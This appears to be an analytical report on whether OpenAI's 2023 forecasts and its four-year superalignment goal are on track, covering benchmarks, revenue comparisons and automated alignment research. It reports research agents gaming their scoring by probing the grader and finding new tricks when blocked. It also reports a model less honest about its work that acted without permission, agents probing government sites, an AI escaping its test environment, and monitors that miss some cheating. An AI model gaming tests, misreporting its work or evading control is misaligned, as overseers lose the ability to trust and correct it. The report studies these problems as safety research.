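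The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but most security professionals would probably still find it very hard.

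### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In mathematics and hacking, unlike in most work, a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. It can check whether a proof is valid or whether an attacker got into a network. Developers can therefore let a model make millions of attempts and reinforce the successful ones. They can't do the same for choosing research topics, because it may take years to learn whether a choice was good, and experts may disagree.

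Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers, but gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" of more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians could still accept the result because they trust the checker, but a business plan or a medical guideline of that length would be useless.

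Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This was a first round with mid-2026 models, and reviewers also reject many papers by people. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a similar result. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job its own staff do, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

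AI's abilities are uneven even within a single workplace. In November OpenAI published figures on how well coding agents did its own researchers' work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Without help, they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours in OpenAI's daily work, compared with about forty hours on METR's tests.

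*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% reliability, benchmark trends predicted time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The measures are not fully comparable, because a company's daily work depends on background knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. But employees need that knowledge too, so the companies' lower figures are probably the better guide to expert skill on the job.

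Whether the forecast comes true by 2033 depends mostly on whether the gap stays the same or keeps growing. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels. If the doubling time were 3.6 months for every kind of work, a field that was 33-fold behind would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months, and one that was 1,000-fold behind would reach it in three years. AI could then exceed experts in most fields well before the deadline. But if the doubling time for open-ended work were a year, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take ten years and miss the deadline.

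Naam thinks the gap is growing, as do Kapoor and colleagues. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. This covers only four months at one company, and the companies had strong reason to work on whatever agents did badly. The evidence so far favours a growing gap, but is too weak to rule out the forecast.

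### Physical work

The forecast's phrase "most domains" could include manual work, which GDPval mostly leaves out because OpenAI chose occupations done mainly on computers. Its 44 occupations are only about 5% of the roughly 830 in official American employment statistics, which include roofers, dental hygienists and cooks. If each of these occupations counts as a domain, AI has to exceed experts in at least 416 of them, and nobody has tested it against professionals in nearly that many.

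Driving is an exception. Kapoor and colleagues say that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, and complain that people resist them anyway. But companies spent well over a decade on driving, and at that pace AI would not have time to learn hundreds of trades one by one. Even if robots that can do real-world tasks arrive in 2027, as Altman thought possible, they would have about six years to become better at those tasks than skilled tradespeople.

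A reader could reasonably take "domains" to mean only fields of knowledge, since OpenAI's leaders were writing about language models. AI has already come a long way towards the threshold on that reading, but it has much left to do if trades also count.

### The output of a large corporation

The second threshold is for AI to carry out "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". Revenue is the easiest measure to find. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Walmart, the world's largest company by sales, had revenue of $611 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, four months before the forecast. Anthropic's annual rate was about a ninth of that.

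The fraction depends on which company is used for comparison. Apple, then the most valuable corporation, had sales of $394 billion in its 2022 financial year, and Microsoft, the second most valuable, had $198 billion. Anthropic was earning about a sixth as much as Apple and a third as much as Microsoft. The comparison should also include OpenAI's and Google's AI revenue, since any company's systems count.

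Revenue is a poor measure of productive activity in Walmart's case, because a shop's sales include the value of goods that other companies made. Walmart paid its suppliers about $464 billion that year, so its own contribution was at most $148 billion or so. Comparing Anthropic with Walmart's total sales makes the threshold look about four times higher than it would be on this measure. (Anthropic also buys a lot from others, mainly computing, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.)

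An AI company's revenue can also be far from the value of the work its systems do. If a firm pays $5 for an AI to draft a contract that would have cost $500 in a lawyer's time, the AI company records only $5. If competition then halves the price and customers order twice as many contracts, revenue stays the same while the amount of work doubles. Revenue also excludes free use and the work that models do inside the companies that built them.

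But revenue can also overstate AI's progress, because customers usually pay for the computing an agent uses even when the agent fails. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At $23,000 a day, one person would use $5.75 million worth in 250 working days, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the results were worth it.

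Hours of work are a better measure in principle. Walmart had about 2.1 million employees, who might work a total of 3.5 billion hours a year. Dividing Anthropic's $68 billion by those hours gives about $19 an hour. If Anthropic's customers got the equivalent of an hour of useful human work for every $19 they spent, its models were doing as much work as Walmart's staff. If they had to spend $190, the models were doing a tenth as much. No public data show which figure is closer. Estimates that AI is a ninth of the way to the threshold, or already past it, differ mostly because they use different measures.

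### Does work under human direction count?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model, so it is debatable whether the AI is "carrying out" the research.

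Work that AI does under human direction can still count. Nearly all of Walmart's employees work under someone's direction, and they still carry out the company's business. But a spreadsheet doesn't carry out an accountant's work just because it adds up the columns. The difference is how much of the job is left for the person. A fair measure is the number of human hours AI replaces, minus the hours people spend instructing it, checking it and fixing its mistakes.

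At OpenAI's own success rates, the time people spend on agents' tasks can offset much of the time the agents save. Suppose people give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and spend half an hour on each, whether or not the agent succeeds. At a success rate of 46%, the agents replace 138 hours of work and people spend 50, a net gain of 88 hours. At the 25% they managed on complex programming, the gain is only 25 hours. If each task needs a full hour of human attention, the gain falls to 38 hours at the 46% rate, and the company loses 25 hours at the 25% rate. Agents that look busy may therefore be saving little time, and a modest rise in reliability can increase the savings substantially.

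The forecast compares AI systems with a corporation by the amount of activity they carry out, and it doesn't require them to work without human managers. Some readers will want AI to run a business by itself before they accept that it matches a corporation, which is a stricter test than the forecast's.

### How could anyone judge the forecast in May 2033?

Anyone judging the forecast must first define "domains" and "productive activity", preferably before the result is known. The three tests below would define both terms. By these tests, the forecast would come true if AI passed the skill test and at least one of the two output tests.

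| Test | AI passes by 22 May 2033 if | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | In over half of all officially listed occupations, professionals who don't know which is which prefer AI's work to an experienced colleague's more often than the reverse | Probably passed for office tasks like those in GDPval, untested in most occupations |
| Output by sales | Companies' combined yearly revenue from AI services exceeds $611 billion, Walmart's sales when OpenAI made the forecast | Anthropic alone at about a ninth |
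| Output by labour | AI replaces over 3.5 billion hours of human work a year, after subtracting the time people spend directing and checking it | Unknown, and possibly anywhere from a small fraction to near the threshold |

The sales test is crude, but it's the easiest to apply because companies publish their revenue. Anthropic alone would pass it if its revenue grew by about 38% a year until May 2033. Its revenue grew by about 47% in just the third quarter of 2026, but such growth cannot continue for long. Falling prices could also hold revenue down even as AI does more work. The labour test is closer to what the forecast described, but it would require large surveys of how people use AI and how long they spend checking its output.

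The skill test is probably the hardest to pass as written, because it includes hundreds of manual occupations. Limiting it to work done on a computer would make it much easier, and whether to do so could well decide if the forecast counts as correct. A judge should also give the AI and the professional the same access to clients, colleagues and background documents. Otherwise the test would share GDPval's main weakness and measure how well AI follows complete instructions, which AI could already do in 2025.

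## Where does the four-year alignment goal stand before July 2027?

OpenAI will almost certainly miss the four-year goal. In December 2026, seven months before the deadline, nobody had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI did not claim to have. Work on an automated alignment researcher, the Superalignment team's intermediate goal, had progressed much further. AI agents could do some alignment research faster and at low cost when a computer could score the results.

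### AI agents on the weak-to-strong problem

The best-known experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes from Anthropic. Its co-authors include Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former member of the Superalignment team. The experiment gave AI agents the problem from that team's first paper, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect labels. Both models were small, with about half a billion and four billion parameters.

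Nine agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked in separate environments and shared their findings on a forum. They came up with methods, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Within five days the agents reached 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels. The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

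One of their simple methods trained the strong model first on the half of the labels the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, already far above the human result.

The comparison favors the agents. The two researchers tuned other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. But a laboratory can buy more agent hours at any time, which was Leike's reason in 2023 for automating the work.

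People also chose the problem, built the test and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and their scores rose more slowly.

The best method carried over from chat data to mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results had vanished in production. That is slightly unfair, because the method tried there had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, not 0.97, and the team suspects that it used the larger model badly. Still, nobody has shown that any of these methods helps to train a leading model.

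The agents also cheated. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from whether the score went up. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed either model's judgement. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers could at least understand the methods the agents proposed, but they expect this to get harder if developers reward agents only for results.

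### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In a follow-up, Anthropic gave Claude ten kinds of alignment failure to fix, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, and rejected methods that made the model less capable. The results ranged from 26% to 96%, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

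On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. However, Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, and the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic sees the result mainly as a reason for people and agents to work together.

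The part most relevant to OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which each aligned model would help align the next, used two of Anthropic's commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with the 72% that Anthropic's normal training closed in the released model.

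This is encouraging evidence for one step. But Sonnet 5 measured its success with tests written by people, who could write them because they understood the failures. Nobody knows how to write such tests for a system far smarter than its examiners. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks.

Claude mostly improved on published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used a single known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. That may be enough for present models, but Leike told Filan in 2023 that a convincing solution for superintelligence would probably look quite different from current methods. He hoped it might include some kind of mathematical guarantee.

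Anthropic had another model check about 1,600 records of the agents' work for cheating, and it found attempts in 39 (2.4%). The company is cautiously optimistic that the model caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning. The rate would matter more at the scale OpenAI had in mind. At the same rate, a million similar research runs would include about 24,000 attempts, and a monitor that caught 99% of them would miss 240.

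Both experiments worked because the agents received a numerical score for their performance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from running experiments to designing good tests. METR's trial in November 2026 showed that models are still poor at designing them.

### OpenAI's own automated researcher

OpenAI now has a later deadline for a similar system. In October 2025, Altman announced two targets, an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

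By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, agents would be doing 76% of the work (3.1 out of 4.1). Leike wanted to automate at least 99% of alignment research, which would take at least 99 agent workdays for each human one on the same measure. But agent and human workdays are not equivalent. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

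The agents mostly write code, monitor training runs and solve technical problems. Very little of their output is high-level planning. So companies have automated much of the routine engineering, as Leike expected in 2023, but people still make nearly all of the choices, which his team had also wanted to automate.

OpenAI's new target for the automated researcher is March 2028, eight months after the four-year goal expires. Leike allowed about a year for aligning superintelligence once that researcher was ready. If OpenAI meets the new target and the last stage still takes a year, the work will end in March 2029, 20 months late.

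The new target may also be lower. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside people may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. That could mean a third, which would make research at most 1.5 times as fast, compared with at most 100 times if AI did the 99% that Leike wanted.

OpenAI still plans to use AI for alignment research. Altman and Pachocki think the company will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, and OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But while the Superalignment team wanted to make its AI researcher trustworthy before handing over the alignment work, OpenAI is now building a general researcher first, partly in the hope that it will help with alignment. The company admits that it does not "yet know how to safely get all the way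 to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

### Are researchers convinced?

OpenAI said in 2023 that a solution would have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. It has not given them one to judge, so by that standard alignment is unsolved. The events of autumn 2026 suggest that researchers aren't fully convinced even about existing models, which is a much easier question.

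In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low to low. METR's best guess was that the new rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples withheld from the public version that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

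METR is one organisation and reviewed one company, but its reasoning applies directly to the four-year goal. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, its safety is no evidence that anyone could align a superintelligence. This source of safety also shrinks as models become more capable.

OpenAI had a clearer failure in September, when it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over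 Safety Concerns*. It was also more likely to continue without asking the user's permission. OpenAI turned to improving its next models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

In late September, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

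On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They described models far more capable than any the two companies had released, and said that some had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Axios article, lists three options that staff were debating: using such models only inside the company, selling narrower products with limited access, or no longer training stronger models.

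It is impossible to say how common these doubts are, because people who tell a reporter about their fears are not a random sample of staff at two large companies, and some of the insiders thought the problems could be fixed. But many of the researchers OpenAI would need to convince work at these two companies, and those researchers know the strongest models better than anyone outside does.

### The case for going step by step

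OpenAI's other answer is that the 2023 goal was the wrong one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to imagine AGI as a sudden break, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. In this view, developers should take small steps and keep testing rather than work "backward from hypothetical end states".

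The Superalignment team worked backwards from a superintelligence that did not exist. If OpenAI's newer view is right, setting a date for solving alignment makes little sense, because each model will bring new problems and developers succeed if they make each model safe enough before moving on to the next.

There is decent evidence that this works for present systems. Anthropic's normal training closed 72% of the measured safety gap in Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's tests caught faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Companies also learn from accidents. In the Fortune interview *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called an AI system's escape from its test environment OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He thought the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that it was aligned and that people could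 monitor and control it.

The same events also count against the approach. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but more deceptive, so developers can't assume that good behaviour carries over from one model to the next. The number of failures could also rise even if the failure rate falls. If each new model misbehaved half as often per task but people gave it four times as many tasks, incidents would double.

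More basically, people can learn from failures only if they notice and survive them. They have done so until now because models make mistakes that people can find. A superintelligence might hide its mistakes or make one that nobody could undo, which is why the Superalignment team wanted to solve the problem in advance. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, saying that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven" and that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep up with progress in capability.

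Slowing down could give alignment researchers more time, but a pause on one model doesn't necessarily give them more chips. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety when it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, and within a week the computing they used to train and experiment on models of that class had fallen by a further 59%. But in the training work OpenAI analysed, increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

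Step-by-step work doesn't meet the goal OpenAI set in July 2023, which was to know how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one, though it may well be the best way to make the next model safer.

### Has OpenAI reported on the goal?

In 2023, Filan asked Leike what would happen if AI became capable enough on schedule but the alignment research turned out harder than expected, which is roughly what has happened. Leike answered, "Well, we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal, right?" He added, "So, we are accountable to that goal."

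OpenAI does not appear to have reported on the four-year goal since it closed the team, or to have withdrawn it. Its statement of safety principles, Altman and Pachocki's plan of June 2026 and the September account of its research all discuss how to align more powerful systems, but none mentions July 2027.

The company has some excuse, since the deadline has not passed and Leike, who made the promise in an interview, no longer works there. But OpenAI published the goal on its website under the names of two senior leaders and used it to recruit researchers. When it closed the team ten months later, it would have been natural to say whether the goal still stood. OpenAI said where the researchers would go but did not mention the deadline.

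OpenAI can report on its goals when it wants to. Altman gave a date when he announced the AI research intern, and OpenAI published the result in the month it was due, with figures and an explanation of how it measured them. OpenAI also thinks AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It has a public deadline for automating AI research, but has not set a new one for knowing how to align the systems that research produces.

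A report on the alignment goal would be useful even if the goal is missed, because, as Leike told Filan, missing it would be evidence about how hard the problem is. But it will be weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked, since the team had ten months instead of four years and, by most accounts, a small part of the compute it expected. Anthropic's experiments are a better test of the idea, and they began to produce results only in the third year of the four.
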